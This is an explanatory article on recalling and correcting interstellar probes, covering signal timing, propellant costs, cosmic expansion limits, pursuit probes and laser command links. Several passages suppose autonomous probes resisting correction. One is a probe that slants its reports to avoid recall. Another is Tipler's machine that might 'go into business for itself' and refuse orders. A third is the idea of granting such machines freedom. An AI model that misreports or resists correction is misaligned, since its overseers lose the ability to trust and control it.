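# Recalling and Correcting Interstellar Probes After Launch

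## What it means to recall or correct an interstellar probe

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star. Nobody has yet launched one at a chosen star. The two Voyager craft are leaving the solar system at about 0.006 percent of the speed of light, and at that speed they would take about 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Proposed probes are much faster, and many designs assume β = 0.1, where β is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Such a probe would still take more than forty years to reach the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, but a radio or laser message would take 4.2 years. The people who launched the probe could therefore change their plans after launch and send new instructions that catch up with it.

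A *recall* is a command that ends or suspends the mission, whether or not the probe returns. A *correction* is a command or software update that changes what the probe does without ending its mission. *Home* means the people, institutions or machines that launched the probe and claim the right to command it. Hardly anyone has written about recalling interstellar probes as a subject in itself. Most discussion of it appears in asides in the debate over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why, if other civilisations exist, we have found no trace of them or their probes.

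### The probes in question

The simplest craft flies past its target without slowing down. Bjørk, in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, simulated fleets of such craft at a tenth of the speed of light (β = 0.1). He chose flybys because braking, surveying the planets and speeding up again would take at least as long as the trip between two stars, so a fleet that stopped would visit at most half as many. Breakthrough Starshot also proposes flybys, using lasers to push swarms of tiny sails to nearby stars, and Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) describes a future in which its successors are sent to every interesting system within 100 light-years. At β = 0.1, a probe crosses a region as wide as Earth's orbit in under three hours, and any instructions for the flyby must be aboard before it begins.

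Other probes are designed to brake and stay at their destination. In 1960 Ronald Bracewell proposed one that would settle in a planetary system, listen for radio signals and repeat them back to their senders. Such a probe can receive commands for as long as its receiver works.

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann), builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to further stars. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, define it only by its ability to copy itself, while Matloff (2022), in *Von Neumann probes*, also requires intelligence. This difference matters because a copier with a fixed program and a machine that reasons about its orders can go wrong in different ways. Neither kind of machine exists. Borgue and Hein's near-term design would reproduce only 70 percent of its mass. It would carry microchips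 from the start and rely on Earth for some navigation. On full replication, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes large self-replicating probes as within immediate human capacity, but Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is sceptical.

### Why home might change its mind

The most obvious reason to recall or correct a probe is a fault, which engineers may find in the design, or in a twin of the probe kept at home, years after launch. In self-replicating probes, faults can also accumulate. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that machines cut, weld and weigh with finite accuracy, so copies deviate from the blueprint "without a single bit being changed" in the computers. A probe might reach its star in working order and then fail to reproduce, but one that makes faulty copies and keeps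 going would be worse for the people who launched it.

A probe's goal may also turn out to be wrong or become outdated. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) expects that after the first million or so systems, the senders would understand how planetary systems form and might care only about those with life or other exceptional features. Probes with orders to survey everything would then need a correction. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 set of letters in *Physics Today*, Gregory Benford feared a more serious mistake: machines that double without limit and use up the raw materials of other solar systems. He thought any society that launched them would "have to exert some control", which meant keeping them within a few hundred parsecs. Even within that limit, an order could take nearly 1,000 years to reach a probe, since 300 parsecs is nearly 1,000 light-years.

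Michaud (2013), in *the ethics of unintended consequences*, asks whether to send a probe to a system where astronomers have already found signs of intelligence, or to avoid it. Michaud, a former US diplomat, considers such a discovery before launch conceivable but not probable. If the discovery comes during the probe's decades of cruise instead, the question becomes whether to recall it. Astronomers on Earth may well find the signs before the probe does, since their telescopes keep improving while the probe carries the instruments it left with.

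Values and attention also shift. Michaud notes that no technological program continues indefinitely, and asks whether people would abandon interstellar probes as they abandoned the Apollo flights to the Moon. Bjørk's small probes need on the order of 100,000 years to cover 40,000 stars, longer than any institution has lasted. This is a problem for recall, because someone has to send the command. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (1981) saw no obstacle to exploration, noting in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a much-discussed 1980 paper, that self-replicating probes would go on exploring the galaxy even if the civilisation behind them died.

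### The chain a command must pass

For a recall or correction to work, all of the following must hold:

1. The message arrives while it can still make a difference.
2. The probe receives it, with its antenna pointed the right way and the signal strong enough to read.
3. The probe judges it genuine.
4. It comes from someone with the right to give the order.
5. The probe obeys.
6. The hardware carries the order out.
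7. The order passes to the probe's copies, including those already under way to other stars.

A *digital signature* is the standard way to check that a message is genuine. The sender makes this code from the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but not forge it. A probe needs to carry only the public key, so a stranger who captured it and took it apart could check commands from home but not sign new ones. A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not whether the signer had the right to give the order. A thief or one faction of a divided home could use the secret key to sign a command that passes the check, which is why rightful authority is a separate condition.

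Whether a probe obeys depends on the program that controls it. A machine is *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown from those entitled to order them, without resisting or manipulating them. A probe that slanted its reports so that its operators never saw a reason to recall it would not be corrigible, even if it had never refused an order.

If each of the seven conditions independently had a 95 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold about 70 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, they would all hold slightly less than half the time. These percentages are only an illustration, because nobody has data on any of this. Michaud observes that new instructions may take years to reach the probe, and more years must pass before the people at home know whether it followed them.

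Copies are probably the hardest part of recalling a self-replicating probe. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, each branching colony first sends out about ten new full probes. If a recall stopped 999 probes in a thousand and the one it missed kept up that rate, there would be about a thousand new probes three generations later. The recall order can also degrade as it passes from one generation to the next. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which models mutated probes as predators on the original ones, considers a mutation that damages a probe's kill code, its built-in means of shutdown. The damaged code might no longer disable the probe at once but still raise its death rate, in which case a recall would reduce the number of probes without eliminating them.

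### What a probe can do on command

Most commands from home, such as switching off, would take few of the probe's resources. A flyby probe that switches off returns no data but still crosses the target system at full speed. In his reply to the *Physics Today* letters, Tipler accepts that a 1,000-ton probe moving at 10% of the speed of light has about 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to roughly 200,000 megatons of TNT. Shutdown alone is therefore the wrong command if home wants to call off the probe because the target is inhabited. It also tends to be permanent, since a probe with its receiver off can't receive another command.

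A probe can also be ordered to skip its target. One that was going to brake can leave its engine off and coast past. A flyby probe needs a sideways push, and the size of the push depends on when the order arrives. One light-year short of the target, a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light (β = 0.1) has ten years to go, and a sideways velocity change of about half a kilometre per second shifts its path by the distance from Earth to the Sun. Chemical thrusters can provide that, but not the 57 kilometres per second needed for the same shift with a month to go.

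A probe that has braked can wait with its receiver on while its operators decide what to do. It can also change its task, which Tipler considered an advantage. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his argument that a von Neumann machine would never become obsolete, because its operators could radio it instructions for building newer equipment at its destination. This amounts to correcting the probe, though Tipler had better hardware in mind rather than safety.

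For self-replicating probes, the most important order is to stop copying, which can leave the rest of the mission intact. The 2012 exploration scheme already has "end nodes", colonies that build a factory and explore their system but send no probes onward, and a correction could turn a branching colony into one of these. Enforcing such an order is harder than giving it. For machines on the Moon, *To evolve or not to evolve* bases a kill switch on tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium at the lunar south pole, since copying stops without these supplies. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, accepts that such switches would not work for interstellar probes, which use whatever materials they find. Ellery suggests a built-in counter that limits the rounds of copying, modelled on the chromosome caps that shorten each time a cell divides, but finds that such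 counters are vulnerable to runaway growth, as in cancer. Borgue and Hein's partial replicator has an almost accidental limit, because it can make no more working copies once it runs out of chips from Earth.

### The price of turning back

Return is another matter, because of propellant. The simple rocket equation is

R = exp(Δv / vₑ)

where R is the mass ratio (the probe's mass before its burns divided by its mass after them), Δv the total change of speed and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. When burns add up, their mass ratios multiply.

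A probe that coasts at 0.1c (10% of the speed of light) and has an exhaust speed of 0.03c might be designed for one burn after launch, to brake at its target. To return home and stop, it would need three burns of that size: one to cancel its outward speed, one to reach 0.1c in the opposite direction and one to brake on arrival.

| Burns after launch | What they allow | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop at the target, or anywhere on the way | 28 |
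| 2 | Stop, then fly back past home at full speed | 786 |
| 3 | Stop, fly back and stop at home | 22,000 |

For every ton left at the end of the trip, the one-way probe begins its cruise with 27 tons of propellant, while the probe that can come back needs about 22,000 tons. Relativity adds only a few percent to these figures. If a probe with propellant for a single burn is ordered to return, it can at best stop between the stars.

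A slower return needs much less propellant. At a return speed of 0.01c, the total change of speed is 0.12c and the mass ratio is about 55, only twice the one-way figure. The trip back from two light-years out would take 200 years, which designers could plan for. But doubling the launch mass of every probe for the chance of recovering a very old one seems a poor use of propellant, since a shutdown command needs none.

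The design for Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's fusion-powered flyby probe, shows the same multiplication. Tipler gives it a mass ratio of 150, including the launch burn, and 20,000, roughly 150 squared, if the craft also brakes at its target. Two more burns of the same size, to come home and stop, would raise the ratio to about 500 million. Tipler estimated the cost of the version that brakes but does not return at 1.4 × 10¹⁴ dollars, nearly all of it for fuel.

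A light sail cannot turn back because it has no engine, and shining more light on it from home only pushes it away faster.

The exception is a self-replicating probe that has reached its target. It can mine propellant there and build a new rocket, as Tipler's plan already requires. It is less clear whether people at home would want it back. Michaud is somewhat reassured that an out-of-control probe would at least be very far away, while Benford feared, among other things, that a deranged machine might return and destroy the biosphere it came from.

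### "Into business for itself"

Tipler, who made self-replicating probes central to the Fermi debate, also worried early on about losing control of them. According to Bjørk, Tipler thought the controlling program would need to be so intelligent that it might "go into business for itself", with unforeseeable consequences. Bjørk adds that a machine that uses the same resources as humans might see them as competitors and try to exterminate them.

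The Catalan text of Tipler's paper gives a different cause, imperfect copying, in which a round of reproduction leaves out the program that keeps the machine under control and the new copy acts independently. The difference matters because recall fails at a different step in each case. A probe too clever to control understands the order and refuses it, while a faulty copy may be unable to recognise an order at all. Stronger signatures would not prevent either failure.

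Tipler offered three answers to the copying error. First, builders could integrate the control program so closely with the rest of the probe that a copy without it would never work. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) calls such a copy a stillbirth and suggests that a simple checksum, a number that reveals whether data have changed, might be enough. Second, the probes would set up colonies of the builders' own species on arrival, and these colonies could destroy any machine that escaped. Third, the builders could accept the loss of control. Tipler considered a von Neumann machine an intelligent being made of metal instead of flesh, and a civilisation that keeps extending rights to more of its members might well grant it freedom. A checksum works well against accidental copying errors, but it would not catch a perfect copy of a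 program that was always going to refuse recall or correction.

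## When a light-speed signal can overtake a probe

A message from home travels at the speed of light, so it always gains on a probe that coasts at constant speed. If the probe is fast, though, a message that leaves late can take a very long time to catch it. To call off a visit, the message has to catch the probe before the probe reaches its target.

### A coasting probe

Suppose a probe leaves at speed βc, where c is the speed of light, and home sends a command T years later. After t years the probe has covered βt light-years and the command has covered t − T. They meet when

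βt = t − T, which gives t = T / (1 − β)

If the probe acknowledges the command at once, its reply has βt light-years to cover and gets home at

t + βt = T(1 + β) / (1 − β)

The table applies these formulas to a command sent one year after launch. All times count from launch, by home's clocks.

| Probe's speed (β) | Command reaches probe | Probe's distance by then | Acknowledgement gets home |
|---|---|---|---|
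| 0.01 | 1.01 years | 0.01 light-years | 1.02 years |
| 0.2 | 1.25 years | 0.25 light-years | 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 9 light-years | 19 years |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 99 light-years | 199 years |

For a command sent ten years after launch, every time and distance is ten times as large. At 0.99c, each day of delay in sending an order postpones its arrival by 100 days. The probe's motion also stretches the message. At that speed, an order that takes an hour to send takes about 14 hours to receive, and a software update that takes a month to send takes more than a year.

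The *decision window* is the time after launch during which home can still send a command that reaches the probe before it arrives at its target. A probe bound for a star at distance D takes D/(βc) to get there and a signal takes D/c, so home can wait for the difference:

W = (D/c)(1/β − 1)

The window for sending a recall signal equals the time by which the probe trails, at its destination, a flash of light that left with it. Lengthening the window by a year therefore delays arrival by a year. As a share of the flight time, the window is 1 − β, whatever the distance. A signal from home can reach the probe before it arrives if sent during the first 80 percent of a flight at 0.2c, but only during the first 1 percent of a flight at 0.99c.

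These windows assume that the reason for the recall arises at home. If a fault occurs aboard the probe at time t, the news reaches home at t(1 + β), and an immediate reply reaches the probe at t(1 + β)/(1 − β). That is 1.5t at 0.2c and 199t at 0.99c.

| Journey | Flight time | Decision window | Latest fault that home can answer before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri (4.24 light-years) at 0.2c | 21 years | 17 years | 14 years after launch |
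| 100 light-years at 0.01c | 10,000 years | 9,900 years | 9,800 years after launch |
| 100 light-years at 0.99c | 101 years | 1 year | 6 months after launch |

If a fault occurs in the last third of the flight to Proxima, controllers on Earth can do nothing about it before the probe arrives. On the century-long flight at 0.99c, they can help only with faults in the first six months.

Controllers at home may also want time for a second attempt. If they send a command and wait for an acknowledgement that never arrives, they must still be able to send the repeat before the window closes. The first command to the Proxima probe must therefore leave within about 11 years of launch instead of 17, and the first command to the 0.99c probe must leave within two days.

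A flyby probe that has to change course must receive its commands some time before arrival. Each year of notice it needs shortens the window for sending them by 1 − β years. If the Proxima probe needs one year to change course, controllers on Earth have about 16 years to decide.

Once a probe has landed or settled into orbit, its former speed no longer affects how long a correction takes. A fault report takes D/c to reach home and the correction takes the same time to return, so a probe 100 light-years away receives the correction 200 years after it reports the fault.

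### Ships that keep accelerating

An engine that never shuts down can keep a ship ahead of a signal for ever, even though the ship never reaches the speed of light. Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel*, work through the case of a ship with a constant acceleration α, as measured by an instrument on board. The ship's *event horizon* is the moment after launch from which no signal sent by home will reach it:

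t_H = c/α

At 1 g, the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface, this time is 0.97 years. The ship's speed keeps approaching that of light, so a signal sent from home 0.97 years after launch gains on the ship more and more slowly and never catches it.

Signals that leave earlier do arrive, but the delay grows quickly. If home sends a question at time T, Messerschmitt and colleagues find that the reply comes back after a further

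T² / (t_H − T)

Half a year after launch, the wait is about six months. It grows to about 12 years at 0.9 years after launch and becomes infinite at the event horizon.

No real engine could accelerate forever, since that would take infinite energy. In the paper's more realistic mission, a ship accelerates at 1 g to the halfway point and then brakes at 1 g until it arrives. Any signal will reach this ship eventually, but only signals that leave home within about 2t_H of launch, or roughly two years, reach it before it lands. Unlike the window for a coasting probe, which grows in proportion to the distance, this one hardly grows. The paper's equations give 1.6 years for Proxima and 1.9 years for a star 1,000 light-years away.

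Messerschmitt and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-light-year trip that lasts about 13.5 years by the ship's clocks. By the time the crew land, they have received only the first 1.9 years of transmissions from home. News of the landing reaches home about 2,002 years after launch.

The same equations show how abruptly home loses the ability to correct the ship. An order sent 0.9 years after launch reaches the ship when it is about 6 light-years out. An order sent at one year reaches it only within 15 light-years of its destination, almost a thousand years after launch. In the five weeks between those dates, the ship goes from being nearly as easy to correct as a spacecraft on a short interstellar trip to being almost impossible to correct in flight.

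A second ship with the same engine could relay messages to the first for only a limited time. If it launched half of t_H after the first, and both kept accelerating indefinitely, only messages it sent during the first eight months of its own flight would reach the first ship.

Builders can widen the window by accelerating more gently or by shutting off the engine earlier and coasting. At a tenth of a g, the event horizon is 9.7 years, and a ship that shuts off its engine soon enough has no blackout during the acceleration. Messerschmitt and colleagues find that on a long trip neither change makes a meaningful difference to the arrival date as measured from home. But more time passes on board, so the ship's equipment and supplies have to last longer. That is a serious drawback for a crew. For an uncrewed probe, it seems a fairly minor drawback in return for staying correctable, if the probe's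 parts can survive the extra years.

### A front of self-replicating probes

Self-replicating probes stop at each star to build copies, which gives signals time to catch up. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, by the mathematician Martin Barlow, has a formula for the speed of the expanding front:

v_front = v / (1 + vT_R/h)

Here v is a probe's speed, h the length of each hop between stars, and T_R the time from a probe's arrival until its copies leave. Barlow assumes a speed of 0.01c, hops of 100 light-years and 1,000 years to build copies. Each generation then takes 11,000 years, and the front moves at 10/11 of the probes' speed. Crossing the galaxy takes about 1,000 generations.

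For recall, the front can be treated as a single probe coasting at 0.0091c. If home sends a stop signal after 5 million years, about halfway through the exploration, the front is about 45,000 light-years away and the signal takes about 46,000 years to reach it. The probes go through about four more generations in that time.

The front advances by less than 1 percent in the four generations, out of a thousand, before the order catches up. But the front is so wide that the probes would reach more than a billion new systems in that time, if they were settling every system and the galaxy's 400 billion or so stars were spread evenly over a flat disc.

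In Barlow's scheme, each colony relays orders to the next, which adds some delay. If each of 450 colonies held the order for a year to check it, the signal would arrive 450 years later, a small delay compared with 46,000 years.

With fast probes, the time spent building copies matters more than the speed. A single probe at 0.99c can stay ahead of a stop signal for 100 times the delay between its launch and the sending of the signal. If such probes made 100-light-year hops and stopped for 1,000 years at each star to build copies, their front would advance at 0.09c, and the signal would reach it 1.1 times the delay after launch. If building copies took ten years, the front would advance at 0.9c, and the signal would reach it about ten times the delay after launch.

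The pause at each star also gives controllers at home more time to stop the copying, because their order only has to arrive before the copies leave. The decision window therefore grows by the length of the pause, T_R. For a target 100 light-years away and a probe travelling at 0.99c, they have one year to call off the arrival but about 1,001 years to prevent the copies from leaving. Builders could secure this extra time by programming a waiting period into every probe, even if its factory could work much faster. This would slow the expansion, and the safeguard would fail if a copy lost that part of its program.

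### The limit set by cosmic expansion

A stop signal sent to coasting probes inside the Milky Way always reaches them eventually. Between distant galaxies it may never arrive, because the expansion of the space between them is accelerating. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) works out the consequences under the standard cosmological model, giving distances as they are today, before further expansion.

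A signal sent from Earth now can eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but none beyond. If a signal also has to come back, the limit is half that, about 8.2 billion light-years, even if the outbound trip is at the speed of light. The first limit is currently shrinking by about one light-year per year, and the second by about half a light-year per year.

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, so the expansion of the universe will not separate them. But in about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut the Local Group off from everything else. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies can exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before then.

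Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, turns these limits into a budget. Olson, a physicist, starts with the distance that light can still cover, R_max, which is about 16.6 billion light-years with slightly different cosmological data. Every stage of a mission uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. A probe that travels to a galaxy at distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses R/v, and each signal between that galaxy and home uses R. If n signals are to pass back and forth after the probe arrives, then

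R/v + nR = R_max, which gives R = vR_max / (1 + nv)

Correcting a probe in response to news from the colony takes two signals, the colony's report and then home's answer, so n = 2.

| Average speed of expansion | Share of the settled volume that can report home | Share that can also receive an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 58% | 36% |
| 0.5c | 30% | 13% |
| Close to c | 13% | 4% |

Olson finds that if expansion is faster than about 0.26c, most of the final settled volume can never send a signal home. He compares settling those regions, as seen from home, to settling the inside of a black hole. Nearby colonies could still communicate with us. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away and could exchange around 2,770 signals with us, enough for about half as many question-and-answer pairs. In the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million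 light-years away, the number of signals falls to around 70.

Home can also send orders without waiting for news from the probe, and these can reach it at greater distances. If a probe is travelling at 0.99c toward the most distant galaxy it can ever reach, home could send an order up to roughly 170 million years after launch and still reach it, but nobody at home would ever learn whether the probe obeyed.

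Ord stresses that the standard model is not settled, and recent observations have added to the doubt. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the model. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) describes evidence that the universe is expanding differently than expected, and a remote possibility that the expansion will one day reverse. However, Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that the acceleration continues.

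Ord's limits roughly apply as long as the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If the acceleration eventually stopped and the universe went on expanding more slowly, signals could reach any galaxy given enough time. None of this affects a probe inside our own galaxy.

### Chasing a probe with a faster one

The senders could also launch a faster probe to catch the first. One proposal from online discussions of space settlement is to deliberately launch probes that are fast enough to reach other galaxies but slow enough to catch. If people later changed their minds about what should happen in those galaxies, they could use more energy to send a faster probe with new instructions.

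A formula in Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a study of competition to settle the universe, gives the time available. A probe that leaves d years after another arrives first if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is the distance in light-years, v₁ is the speed of the first probe and v₂ that of its pursuer, both as fractions of the speed of light. With v₂ = 1 this is the decision window for a signal, so a pursuing probe always has to leave earlier than a message would. On a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, a probe at 0.5c gives home 2.5 million years to send a message and 2.2 million years to send a pursuer at 0.9c. If the first probe travels at 0.9c and the pursuer at 0.99c, the times fall to about 280,000 and 250,000 years. The pursuer then also needs almost five times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the probe it is chasing.

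When the first probe is slow, sending a correction by a faster probe instead of by signal leaves only slightly less time to act. Barlow suggests "fast packets", small probes at 0.1c that carry software updates too large for a radio link between colonies. Over a 100-light-year hop, such a packet could leave up to 9,000 years after a main probe travelling at 0.01c and still arrive first, while a signal could leave up to 9,900 years after it.

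Catching up with a probe is easier than staying beside it, because staying requires the pursuer to lose its extra speed. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* describes how tiny craft travelling at about 0.2c could do this. The later craft leave faster than the earlier ones, and drag from the thin gas between the stars slows them so that their speeds match as they come together. These craft all cooperate to assemble a swarm. Meeting an old probe that had drifted off course would be harder, and forcing it to change its behaviour would be harder still.

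A common objection to the proposal is that if home can build probes fast enough to catch the slow ones, it should send the fast ones in the first place, since they would arrive earlier even with the same instructions. This is convincing if home cares most about early arrival. It is weaker if home expects to learn something important during the flight, because a slower probe leaves more time to stop it from arriving at all.

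But a slow probe gives home even more time to send a message, which would cost far less than a pursuer and could carry new goals or an argument for changing the old ones. The probe only has to be built to receive it. For a working probe that accepts correction, messages are clearly better. Pursuit makes sense mainly as a backup for when a probe can no longer receive messages or rejects commands, since a pursuer could destroy it or reach the target first and stop it from settling there.

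Early interstellar probes may be followed by faster ones even if no one plans a pursuit. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) discusses when to launch if propulsion keeps improving, a problem the astrophysicist René Heller calls the incentive trap. A crew or probe that leaves too early may arrive after others that left later. Andrew Kennedy calculated in 2006 that if travel speeds grew by 1.4 percent a year, the shortest total time to reach Barnard's Star, including the wait before launch, would be 712 years.

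Heller's own estimate is more favorable to launching soon. If speeds double every 15 years, there is no benefit in waiting for a faster probe when the target can be reached within about 22 years, Centauri Dreams reports. For Alpha Centauri, that requires 19.6 percent of the speed of light, just under the 20 percent that Breakthrough Starshot plans. Much slower probes are likely to have faster successors on the way before they arrive, and those successors could carry corrections. A probe traveling at 20 percent of the speed of light probably won't be overtaken, so its operators should rely on signals.

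### Slower probes or later launches

Every extra year of decision window delays arrival by a year, so keeping a probe recallable for longer means sending it more slowly. Within the galaxy, the only drawback is the delay. A star 100 light-years away will still be there after the 10,000 years a probe takes to reach it at 0.01c, compared with 101 years at 0.99c.

On the largest scales, slow probes lose most of their possible destinations because distant galaxies move out of reach during the journey. The volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of its speed. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) puts this volume at 0.8 percent of the theoretical maximum for a probe traveling at 0.2c and nearly 75 percent for one at 0.9c. At 0.1c, it is 0.1 percent of the maximum.

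Waiting before launch loses far fewer galaxies than travelling slowly. According to Ord, a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 percent. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. A civilisation worried about sending the wrong instructions could therefore think for a million years, launch at nearly the speed of light, and lose very few galaxies compared with one that launched immediately at 0.2c.

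If home wants to be able to correct colonies after they are established, limiting how far probes travel also works better than limiting their speed. By Olson's formula, a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light could hear from a new colony and answer it out to about 5.5 billion light-years. At 0.2c the limit is 2.4 billion. Fast probes can reach more places that home can correct and more that it can't, but home could choose not to send probes to the places it can't. Slow probes are still better when the arrival itself is dangerous, for example if a probe might harm an inhabited system before any correction could get there.

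Competition makes waiting and restraint difficult. Sandberg assumes that whoever claims a system first keeps it, because the owners could destroy its resources before an invader took them. If two groups start at the same time with equal technology and know each other's plans, the richer group can send faster probes to the same targets and win every one. A group can also put itself permanently beyond its rivals' reach by settling far enough away. Competition with other civilisations is a similar reason to hurry. Under these conditions, a group that chose slow probes so it could recall them would lose its targets to a group that did not care about recall.

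In Sandberg's analysis, however, the earliest launch is not always the best. Over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so rivals who expect better technology have a reason to wait. The weaker group has the most to gain from launching early and in secret, since it would lose an open race against equally advanced rivals.

Flying directly to a distant target is not always the fastest way to reach it. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years, at 0.83c. Its rival can initially reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years. This is mildly encouraging for recall, because it gives even competitive groups a reason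 to start with nearby systems, where orders take years to arrive instead of millennia.

Even so, a group cannot safely choose slow probes or a long wait unless its rivals do the same. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, and that bad rules, or none, when groups lose contact could lead to major waste. The parties would therefore have to agree on speeds or launch dates while they could still inspect one another's launch sites. If one of them broke the agreement and sent a probe at 0.99c to a star 100 light-years away, the others would have no authority to recall it. To get there first with a probe at 0.999c, they would have to launch within eleven months.

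## Sending and installing a correction across light-years

A command sent in time must also arrive bright enough for the probe to read. A beam spreads as it travels, and after the 4.25 light-years to Proxima Centauri, nearly all of its light misses the probe. Most published designs for interstellar links cover the data a probe sends home, but the same equations apply to commands sent to the probe.

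### How much light reaches the probe

Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, gives the Friis transmission equation for the power that a receiver collects:

P_r = P_t A_t A_r / (λ² r²)

P_t is the transmitted power, A_t and A_r are the areas of the transmitting and receiving mirrors or antennas, λ is the wavelength and r is the distance. The equation assumes no losses in the air, the optics or the electronics. Received power rises as the wavelength shortens, so interstellar designs mostly use lasers. At Proxima's distance, a 10-watt radio transmitter with a 1-metre dish delivers 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ watts to a 70-metre antenna on Earth. A 10-watt laser with a 1-metre mirror delivers 27 million times as much to a 10-metre telescope, which is still only about two photons per second.

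These examples are for signals sent from the probe to Earth. Because the equation multiplies the areas of the two mirrors, 10 watts sent through the 10-metre telescope would also deliver about two photons per second to the probe's 1-metre mirror. But a transmitter on Earth can use far more power than a probe can. Bailer-Jones puts the most powerful long-running lasers at about 1 megawatt, which would raise the count to 190,000 photons per second.

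From the probe, this laser appears right next to the Sun. Even through a filter only 0.1 nanometres wide, the Sun would supply roughly 4 million photons per second, about twenty times the signal. Short pulses help by concentrating the signal into intervals so brief that little sunlight arrives. *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021) considers how to signal to an alien probe in our own solar system, where sunlight reflected from Earth drowns out a continuous laser. A 10-nanosecond pulse could put about ten photons on that probe's receiver, while the background supplies less than one in the same time. At Proxima's distance, the 10-metre telescope would need about 50 joules per pulse to deliver ten photons, and the Sun would add 0.04.

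A laser averaging 1 megawatt could send 19,000 such pulses per second, though no existing laser combines that power with pulses that short. If each pulse carries one bit by arriving slightly early or slightly late, the link runs at 19,000 bits per second. One bit per pulse is a cautious assumption, since laboratory experiments have reached 10 to 20 bits per photon.

A light-sail mission already has a much bigger transmitter in its launch laser. Parkin (2018), in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, budgets $8 billion for a ground-based laser array that would push a 4.1-metre sail to 0.2c in nine minutes. Eubanks, Blase and colleagues (2023), in *Swarming Proxima Centauri*, propose using the 100-gigawatt launch laser to stay in contact with a swarm of tiny probes during their 20-year cruise. An array one kilometre across has 10,000 times the area of the 10-metre telescope, so at the same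 power it puts 10,000 times as much light on the probe.

The table assumes a 1-metre mirror on a probe at Proxima's distance, an ideal link and one bit for every ten photons.

| Transmitter | Bits per second | Stop command (1,000 bits) | Update (1 gigabyte) | Update (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts, 10-metre telescope | 0.19 | 1.5 hours | 1,300 years | 1.3 million years |
| 1 megawatt, 10-metre telescope | 19,000 | 0.05 seconds | 5 days | 13 years |
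| 1 megawatt, 1-kilometre array | 190 million | 5 microseconds | 42 seconds | 12 hours |

A real link would do worse, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but a stop command would still take seconds at most with either of the larger transmitters. Getting data back is harder because the probe has little power. One design in Bailer-Jones's survey, with a 100-watt transmitter on the probe and a 30-metre telescope on Earth, returns 266 bits per second, with one bit in a thousand wrong.

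That error rate might be tolerable in a picture, but it would mean 8 million wrong bits in a one-gigabyte program. On Earth, a computer that receives a damaged file can request the missing parts again, but at Proxima the request and the repeat would take 8.5 years. The sender therefore has to include enough redundancy from the start. One good method is a fountain code, which turns the update into a long stream of packets and lets the probe rebuild the update from any sufficiently large set of them.

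### Aiming at a probe that home cannot see

A large array is so effective because its beam is narrow, but a narrow beam can easily miss the probe. A beam's width at distance r is roughly λr/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the transmitter's diameter. At Proxima, the beam from the 10-metre telescope is about 4 million kilometres wide, while the beam from the kilometre-wide array is only about 40,000 kilometres wide, or three times the Earth's diameter.

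Controllers at home have to predict where the probe will be when the signal arrives, using measurements from the launch and any data the probe has sent since. During the 21-year flight to Proxima, an error of 3 centimetres per second in the probe's sideways speed adds up to 20,000 kilometres, enough to move it from the centre of the array's beam to the edge. The telescope's wider beam allows an error of 3 metres per second.

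Probes that steer themselves are even harder to reach with a signal. Eubanks and colleagues estimate that the drag manoeuvres that bring their swarm together could also give a probe a sideways speed of about 1 kilometre per second. At that speed it would drift 315 million kilometres in ten years, about twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Controllers on Earth could direct these manoeuvres at first, but the signal delay would soon force the probes to make them on their own.

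Operators at home can make up for poor aim with power. If they defocus the full 100-gigawatt beam to cover everywhere the probe could have drifted in those ten years, a 1-metre mirror on the probe would still collect about 1.3 million photons per second, nearly seven times as many as from the 1-megawatt telescope with perfect aim. A 1-centimetre lens, more realistic for a probe weighing a few grams, would collect about 130 per second. Against the background of sunlight, that is enough for roughly one bit per second, so a stop command would take about a quarter of an hour.

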